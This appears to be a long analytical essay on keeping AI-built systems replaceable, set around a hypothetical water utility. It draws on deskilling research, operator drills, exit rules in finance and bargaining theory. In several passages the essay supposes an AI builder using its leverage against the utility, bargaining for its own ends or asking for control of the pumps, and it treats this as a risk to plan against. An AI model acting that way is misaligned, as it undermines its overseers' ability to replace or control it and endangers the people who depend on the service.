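This problem is much older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mainly covers process industries, where an automatic controller does the routine work and a human operator has to take over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move the output of a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again, because the sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use. The takeover also tends to come when the process is behaving strangely, so it needs more skill than ordinary running did.

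Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had gained through manual work, which later operators would not have. A utility that automates its pumps this year might look safe for a decade, until the operators who used to run them by hand retire.

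Operators need to know what the process has been doing in the past few hours. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a program has no time to do so.

People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly, the pump program runs the pumps a little longer each night, and the tank levels look normal until the pumps can't keep up.

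Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument and doesn't measure how fast these skills fade. Recent studies of AI users provide some measurements, but none involved pumps.

### Learning a system with an AI's help

New staff start without the manual skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. A random half could ask an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete answer. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

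The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010), a difference of about 15%, though Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, which a utility's engineer would have to do if the builder disappeared. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned more as a result.

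The study assigned the assistant at random, so the assistant probably caused the lower scores. But the study measured what people learned in about an hour, not whether they lost existing skills, so it is better evidence about a utility's new engineers than about its experienced ones. Nobody retook the quiz a month later.

How people used the assistant may matter a lot. Four programmers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how they worked, so the difference could come from the programmers themselves rather than the method.

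*(Im)Paired Programming* also tested whether people could extend their code without the agent. The 54 students first built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and the others with a chatbot that gave only short generic examples. The agent's users built better games. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better at this too, but worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of their starting code. A stronger background in web programming didn't clearly help the agent's users. So a utility that hired a good programmer but had an agent make every routine change might still struggle without the agent.

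In other experiments, access to AI had mixed effects on how well people performed without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. In another experiment, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

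*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 participants, in which people who lost access to an AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short experiments of this kind don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

One possible explanation for most of these results is that people learn from the thinking they do themselves, and that an AI does harm when it takes over that thinking. Fan considers this a strong candidate, but not an established explanation, because no trial in the review randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did.

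### Losing a skill people already had

The best-known evidence about experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

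In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study compares two periods and has no control group, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could adjust only for differences they had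 recorded. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. Either the AI made up for only about half of a real loss of skill, or something else had changed.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

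This trial doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to allow a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones had many more months of practice by the end, which could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Unaided performance might drop while people have an AI to rely on and recover once it is gone, but a gradual recovery would be little help to a utility whose tanks run dry in 14 hours.

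Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without the AI did not fall after it was introduced, although the doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

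If the Polish doctors did get worse, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, since they still did almost half of their examinations without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That mechanism differs from the one Bainbridge described, and it makes practice sessions look like a less reliable remedy. A utility should therefore measure how well its operators perform unaided rather than assume that regular practice has kept them good at it.

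### Procedures that keep people in practice

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where this isn't practical, she recommends simulators. A very crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Training should also give operators practice in working out unfamiliar problems.

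| Procedure at the water utility | How often | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One operator runs one pump by hand | An hour in every shift | Keeps up the feel for valves and timing |
| Operators diagnose faults on a simulator | Monthly | Practises rare emergencies |
| Staff make a real software change with the builder blocked | A week every three months | Keeps up maintenance skill and shows gaps in the manual |
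| Full drill without the program or the builder | Twice a year | Tests whether the present staff can take over in time |

The frequencies are guesses, since there is no good evidence about how often operators need to practise. The utility should adjust the frequencies if performance slips.

Operators can run the system by hand only if its manual mode works without the program. A "manual" button on the builder's screen that sends commands through the builder's software stops working when the software does. The utility needs switches wired directly to the pumps, and gauges wired directly to the tanks. Bainbridge endorses a similar arrangement for displays, with direct wiring for the main information and software for the detail. She also recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, because an operator won't know to take over from a program that still seems to be working.

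Running the system unaided also requires enough people. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and about five to cover holidays and illness. If manual running takes two people at a time, the utility needs about ten who can do it. An operator should count towards the ten only if she has run the pumps by hand recently, say in the past six months. A utility that has cut its staff to four could arrange to borrow the rest from neighbouring towns, provided those operators join the drills.

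AI could help operators practise. In one trial that Fan reviews, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Running pumps is a very different skill, but the work could be divided in the same way, with the operator deciding what to do on the simulator and the AI commenting afterwards. Preferably, this should not be the AI that built the system, because it could learn from the sessions what the operators can't do.

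### A drill for the water utility

The time limit for operators to take over should be based on how quickly the tanks drain. Suppose the east tank normally stands at 84% and loses six points an hour when all the pumps stop. It would reach the hospital's 60% reserve in four hours and be empty in 14. On the hottest day of the year, when demand is twice as high, it would reach the reserve in two hours. The operators should therefore be able to take over within two hours.

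1. On a day that the operators don't know in advance, a supervisor disconnects the pump program from the controllers and blocks the builder's model on the network. The program stays ready on its own machine in case the drill goes wrong.
2. The supervisor draws the name of one operator on the shift, who then takes no further part. This keeps the result from depending on a single veteran.
3. The remaining operators, with a replacement from the on-call list, start the pumps by hand. They and the next shifts run the plant for 24 hours. At least one person on each shift should have joined after the handover.
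4. Meanwhile, an engineer restores the program on a blank computer from the utility's own backup, using the paper instructions, and tests it on the simulator.
5. The staff connect the restored program to the pumps and watch it for an hour before they leave it in control.

The utility passes if the operators have the pumps under control within two hours, the east tank stays above 65%, the pressure stays within its legal limits, and the engineer has the program working within the 24 hours. Any call to the builder is a failure. If the tank drops to 65%, the supervisor reconnects the original program at once, which also counts as a failure but leaves the hospital's reserve intact.

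The 24-hour limit depends on how long the staff could run the utility by hand. If they could do so for three days, a one-day restoration leaves time for a second attempt. A utility with fewer staff would need a shorter limit.

Drill times are useful even when the operators pass. If operators pass three drills but take 40 minutes to gain control in the first, 60 in the second and 90 in the third, they may well fail the next one. The utility should find out why they are slowing down before that happens. It should also hold the next drill earlier if several operators leave at once or the program changes a lot. The drill tests the people who will have to run the system without the builder, whereas the maintainer test at handover uses strangers to find out what the documents can teach.

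### Exit plans in finance

Financial regulators have the most detailed requirements for leaving a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house, test the plans sufficiently, and review them periodically.

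Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, expects firms to develop, maintain and test an exit strategy for each material outsourcing arrangement. Under the *Business continuity and exit plans* chapter of the PRA's *SS2/21*, the strategy should cover both stressed exits, which follow events such as the supplier's failure or insolvency, and non-stressed exits, which are planned for commercial, performance or strategic reasons. *SS2/21* also applies to the UK branches of overseas banks and insurers.

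The distinction is useful for a water utility because a plan for one kind of exit may be worthless for the other. A plan to change builders when the contract ends can include a month of questions to the old builder, which is impossible if the builder disappears without warning. The Pentagon's removal of Claude was closer to a planned exit, because users could keep working with the old model while they learned the new one's weaknesses.

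The PRA judges plans mainly by whether a firm can keep its important services within their impact tolerances, which are limits the firm sets on how much disruption it can accept. The two-hour limit in the drill is such a tolerance. Under it, the utility can choose to recover by hand, with a second builder or from a backup, as long as the town has water.

It is much less clear how often firms rehearse these plans. A "test" could be anything from a meeting to discuss the document to a real transfer of customers' accounts, and there seems to be little public evidence of how many firms carry out real transfers. A full rehearsal would be risky for a bank because the bank would have to move live accounts to another system and back. The existence of a rule is therefore weak evidence that firms could leave a supplier in a crisis.

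Even a planned exit can go badly. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers from systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform built by a company in its new owner's group. The data arrived intact, but the platform immediately began failing, many customers couldn't use their accounts, and the bank didn't return to normal until December. Regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022. TSB had years to prepare and its old supplier was still in business, so a stressed exit would presumably have been harder. One case is little evidence of how banks usually fare, but it does show that a successful data export is a poor test of whether the service will run.

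The utility can rehearse more realistically than a bank, because it can switch its pumps to manual for a day and switch them back.

### Work that nobody could do by hand

Some automated work is too fast for people. If a valve slams shut, the pressure wave can burst a pipe within seconds, before an operator has read the alarm. Other work requires too much calculation. A program might use electricity prices and a demand forecast to recalculate the cheapest combination of 40 pumps every five minutes, which operators couldn't do by hand. Bainbridge points out that people can't check such decisions as the computer makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

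Where people can't do the program's work themselves, the replaceability requirement can be a safe way to stop or a simpler substitute that people can run.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Shutting down a water supply is expensive, and an aircraft can't stop in the air, so these processes have to be kept stable instead. When a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process. For the pressure wave, the utility can install a mechanical relief valve, which needs no software and which any competent fitter can replace.

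A simpler substitute can be nearly as valuable as the original. Suppose the 40-pump program is worth 100 a year, and a fixed timetable that the operators can follow would supply the same water but cost 15 more in electricity. F is then 85 and the builder's leverage is 7.5, even though nobody at the utility could do the program's calculations. The operators would need to practise with the timetable, and an engineer would need to revise it whenever the utility added a well or district.

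The substitute timetable can become inadequate even if the staff keep it up to date. After the program has run well for a few years, the utility may sell an old reservoir because careful scheduling has made it unnecessary, or connect new housing that it could not supply on a hot day using the timetable. Each decision saves money and seems reasonable while the program is running. Before making such a decision, the utility should run the proposed system on the simulator with the timetable in control, and weigh any loss of water against the savings.

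## What the requirements cost

Nearly everything that makes a builder replaceable costs money, including keeping an old reservoir so that operators can manage with a simple timetable. Someone has to produce the manual, tests and build instructions, and people have to spend time understanding and checking the system. A backup builder needs a contract and regular practice. A program that people can follow may also perform worse than a more opaque one.

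Suppose these costs come to 6 units a year for the water utility, on the same invented scale where the pump software is worth 100.

| Cost | Invented amount per year | What AI does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the handover material | 0.5 | Makes it much cheaper |
| People's time to understand and check | 3 | Helps with each page, but produces more pages |
| A backup builder | 1 | Makes the builder cheaper, but people still have to check its work |
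| Performance lost to a plainer design | 1.5 | Finds good simple designs faster, but also improves the complicated ones |

If AI halved the cost of the handover material and of the backup builder, the total would fall only to 5.25, because most of the cost is for human attention.

### Writing faster than anyone can read

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral source. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 Claude sessions worked on it at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed all of Bun's tests and Sumner merged it. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three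 engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines would take one person about 1,340 hours, or 33 full-time weeks. The Rust version has since grown to about 780,000 lines, which would take 1,950 hours. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, reading that version once would cost $195,000, more than it cost to write. The reading speed is a guess, but even at 2,000 lines an hour, one person would need almost ten weeks to read the code, which Claude wrote in 11 days.

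Sumner read much of the code but not all of it. He relied on a test suite with about a million checks, and on other sessions of Claude that he had told to assume the code was wrong and look for the reason. The port still broke 19 things, all since fixed. One involved a check in the original code that also performed a necessary step, adding a file to a list. Rust leaves checks of that kind out of the released version, so the file was no longer added. The line looks almost the same in both languages, and a careful reader could easily have missed the difference.

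Bun was also an unusually easy program to take over. The team already knew its design, and Claude translated it so closely that Sumner finds the new code very similar to the old. In Naur's terms, the programmers kept their theory of the program. A utility that receives an entirely new program starts without such a theory, and probably without a test suite built over years.

Engineers who spend a year writing a program know it well by the end, and a buyer that keeps them gets that knowledge at no extra charge. A buyer of AI-written code has to pay separately for people to understand it. This makes replaceability a bigger share of the price, but the total may still be lower. At $100 an hour and 1,800 hours a year, Sumner's three engineers would have cost $540,000, while Claude's work plus one full reading of the code comes to $360,000.

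The bottleneck is also much less serious for small systems. A pump program of 20,000 lines would take 50 hours to read, and most utilities could spare the time. They would have more trouble if the builder added 20,000 lines every month.

### What happens when output doubles

A company can avoid the work of reading code by reading less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues normally review before the code is merged. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

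The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this rise had causes other than AI. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The company's number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviews by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. To keep each reviewer's workload the same, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had.

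Quality didn't drop suddenly. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair. But these measures miss outages and don't show whether the code is maintainable. The study is good evidence that a company under pressure to produce more will cut back on human understanding, and that a count of merged changes won't reveal this. It doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had become unavailable.

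A similar but less uniform pattern appears in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, and later fell below 30%.

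AI can help people read code as well as write it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. But the results don't support the claim that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code. They don't show that AI review makes the problem worse either, since developers with too much to review may be the ones who turn to AI. For the utility, this help counts only towards the assisted version of the requirement.

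### More code, but not many more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap between commits and releases, because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers didn't calculate the agents' effect on releases because agents can't release software directly. Without agents, commits rose by 140%, still more than four times the rise in releases.

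Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start out equally important, with A for the amount of AI-written code and H for human effort, the relationship at one stage of production is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

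where A and H both start at 1. Doubling the code while people work as much as before raises output by about 21%. An unlimited amount of free code would raise it by only 26%.

An hour of an engineer's attention has become more valuable because more unfinished work is waiting for it. A company that spends that hour studying old code to keep it replaceable gives up more new software than it would have a few years ago. This is a reason to expect the requirements to feel burdensome even where the wages spent on meeting them haven't changed.

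However, the study does not estimate the burden of meeting the norms. Human work such as testing, polishing and finding out what customers want delays releases, but much of it has nothing to do with whether a stranger could maintain the code. A company can also release software that nobody there understands. The data leave out most software that organisations write for their own use, which is the kind a water utility needs.

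### Choosing a worse design to bargain better

A buyer may deliberately accept lower performance. *Organizational Design and Technology Choice under Intrafirm Bargaining* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) models a firm whose employees can renegotiate their pay because no contract can bind them to stay. If someone leaves, the firm can't find a replacement in time for production and has to bargain again with everyone who remains. If each negotiation splits the gain equally, the firm ends up with the average of what it would earn, at ordinary market wages, at every staffing level from no employees to full staff. Its earnings therefore depend partly on how well it would do with some employees missing.

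An earlier version, *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993), gives an example with two employees who could earn nothing elsewhere. With technology A, the first employee adds 4 to output and the second adds 2. With technology B, the first adds 2 and the second adds 4. Both technologies produce 6, but the firm keeps (0 + 4 + 6)/3, or 3.33, with A and only (0 + 2 + 6)/3, or 2.67, with B. The firm would still prefer A if A's total output were 5.5, because it would then keep 3.17.

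The firm may also hire people it doesn't need. Suppose one worker produces 6, a second adds only 1, and either could earn 2 elsewhere. With one worker, the firm pays a wage of 4 and keeps 2. With both, it pays each worker 2.33 and keeps 2.33. It hires the second worker even though he would produce more in another job, because his presence weakens the first worker's bargaining position. A utility does much the same when it pays for a backup builder it rarely uses.

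With a single builder, the same rule gives the utility the average of V and F, which agrees with the earlier formula for leverage. An intricate program worth 100 with the builder's help and 40 without leaves the utility with 70. A plain program worth 90 with help and 80 without leaves it with 85. If the utility expects to bargain, it should choose the plain program, even though that program does less for the town in any year the builder cooperates.

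Stole and Zwiebel treat such choices as distortions and point out that the waste would disappear if employees could pay in advance for their jobs the amount they expect to gain from bargaining later. A software supplier does something similar when it charges little to build a system and expects to profit from the repairs. If the utility got the intricate program for 30 less, it would have no financial reason to prefer the plain one. But a discount is poor compensation if the builder later asks for something that money can't easily replace, such as control of the pumps.

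They argue from theory and don't estimate how much efficiency real firms give up. Military buyers sometimes pay separately for data rights or a second supplier, but good figures are hard to find. In 2007 GAO estimated that the F-35 fighter's engine programme would cost $53.4 billion over its lifetime with one supplier, and that keeping a second would require an extra investment of $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, or roughly 7% to 8%. It calculated that savings of 10.3% to 12.3% from competition would repay the investment and, based on earlier engine competitions, thought savings of that size were reasonable to expect. The Pentagon ended the second engine in 2011, so nobody learned whether the estimate was right. Preparing a second AI builder should cost much less than preparing a second engine supplier, since an AI builder doesn't need its own factory.

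### Whether understandable systems perform worse

Performance may drop less than buyers assume. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a model people can understand must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as temperature or day of the week.

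Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could understand the results, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

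Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but she reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. With so many entries on each COMPAS form, if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

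Later evidence mostly supports her on structured data. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared understandable models with standard ones on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. Language is harder. Researchers at OpenAI reported the same year that setting most of a language model's weights to zero made its internal workings easier to follow but also made it less capable. Using larger models reduced this loss, though the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable as they grew.

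The utility's demand forecast is close to Rudin's examples because it depends on things like weather, holidays and past use. The utility could ask the builder for both a simple forecast and a neural network, and compare them on last year's records. If the simple one were 1% less accurate, the utility could decide whether being able to understand the forecast was worth that loss. Asking for both adds little work now that an AI can write them in an afternoon.

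Her argument applies less well to decisions that need a lot of calculation. Presenting the 40-pump program more simply would not save the 15 that the fixed timetable adds to the electricity bill. Keeping the timetable only as a fallback takes staff time, but it adds the 15 to the bill only when the program is unavailable.

### When the norms pay for themselves

Suppose that the norms cost the utility 6 a year whether or not the builder causes trouble, and that they reduce the builder's leverage from 30 to 7.5, as in the earlier example. If p is the chance in a given year that the builder uses its leverage, the utility can expect

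- 100 − 30p without the norms
- 94 − 7.5p with them

A utility with a cooperative builder loses 6 by having the norms. The two amounts are equal when 22.5p = 6, so the norms produce an expected net gain once the chance of a hold-up exceeds about 27% a year. That threshold is high, since none of the withdrawals in 2026 involved an AI bargaining for its own ends.

The threshold falls quickly if the utility would do very badly alone. F can be negative, because a town without water may suffer fires and disease that do far more damage than the software is worth. The table assumes that the norms raise F to 85 in every case.

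| F without the norms | Leverage without the norms | Chance of a hold-up at which the norms pay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 27% |
| 10 | 45 | 16% |
| −100 | 100 | 6.5% |
| −500 | 300 | 2.1% |

Raising F from −500 to 85 for only 6 a year may be unrealistic. If the same spending raised F only to −200, the norms would halve the leverage, from 300 to 150, and the threshold would be 4%.

By contrast, a utility that can easily hire another AI gains little from the norms. If its F is already 80, they save at most 2.5, which is less than their cost of 6, even when a hold-up is certain. It should drop the expensive norms and keep cheap ones, such as a good backup of the code.

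The norms are easier to justify as protection against the builder disappearing, because they then reduce the loss from 60 to 15. If the loss builds up evenly over the year, they are worth adopting once the utility expects the builder to be absent for about seven weeks a year, or 13% of the time. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would not have been enough on its own. The risk of a hold-up adds to the risk of absence, so a utility that puts the chance of a hold-up at 10% needs to expect only about a month of absence.

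The norms might also make a hold-up less likely, since a builder has less reason to threaten a utility that can manage without it. If the norms reduced the chance of a hold-up to 5%, they would be worth their cost whenever that chance had been above about 21%. But nobody has measured how often AI builders hold out, so any value of p is a guess. The size of F is a better guide for most buyers because they can test it.

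### Who pays and who can avoid paying

The utility pays for the norms every year, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose F is 40 on the utility's books and −100 once the losses of the hospital and the residents are included. If the chance of a hold-up is 10%, the norms are worth the cost to the town but not to the utility. A manager who expects to leave in three years has even less reason to spend the money, since a successor will probably have to deal with any hold-up.

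Competition adds to the problem. If two private companies bid to run the town's water, one can offer a lower price by leaving out the drills and the outside tests. The difference won't show in the quality of the water until something goes wrong. A company that paid for the drills and tests might lose the contract long before it benefits from them.

AI developers face similar pressure. A developer could train its model to write smaller programs and to stop when the customer's engineers fall behind, but the model would then look slow beside a rival's. Customers can see that speed in a demonstration, but not how hard the code will be to maintain. Similarly, Rudin argues that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers learned that a few simple rules work as well, and she sees no solution except policy. A supplier may still volunteer a second source, as Farrell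 and Gallini argue, but only if its customers already worry about depending on it.

A rule requiring every bidder to meet the norms would remove the advantage of leaving them out. M-25-22 does this for some federal contracts by requiring terms on lock-in. Utilities that use the same software could share the cost of a manual and a maintainer test, though each would still have to train its own operators.

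Rules work best when they require work that an inspector can check. An inspector can confirm that a supplier delivered a manual, which an AI can write cheaply, much more easily than that anyone understood it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests still had a person's approval but no comments, and the records don't show how closely those people had read the code.
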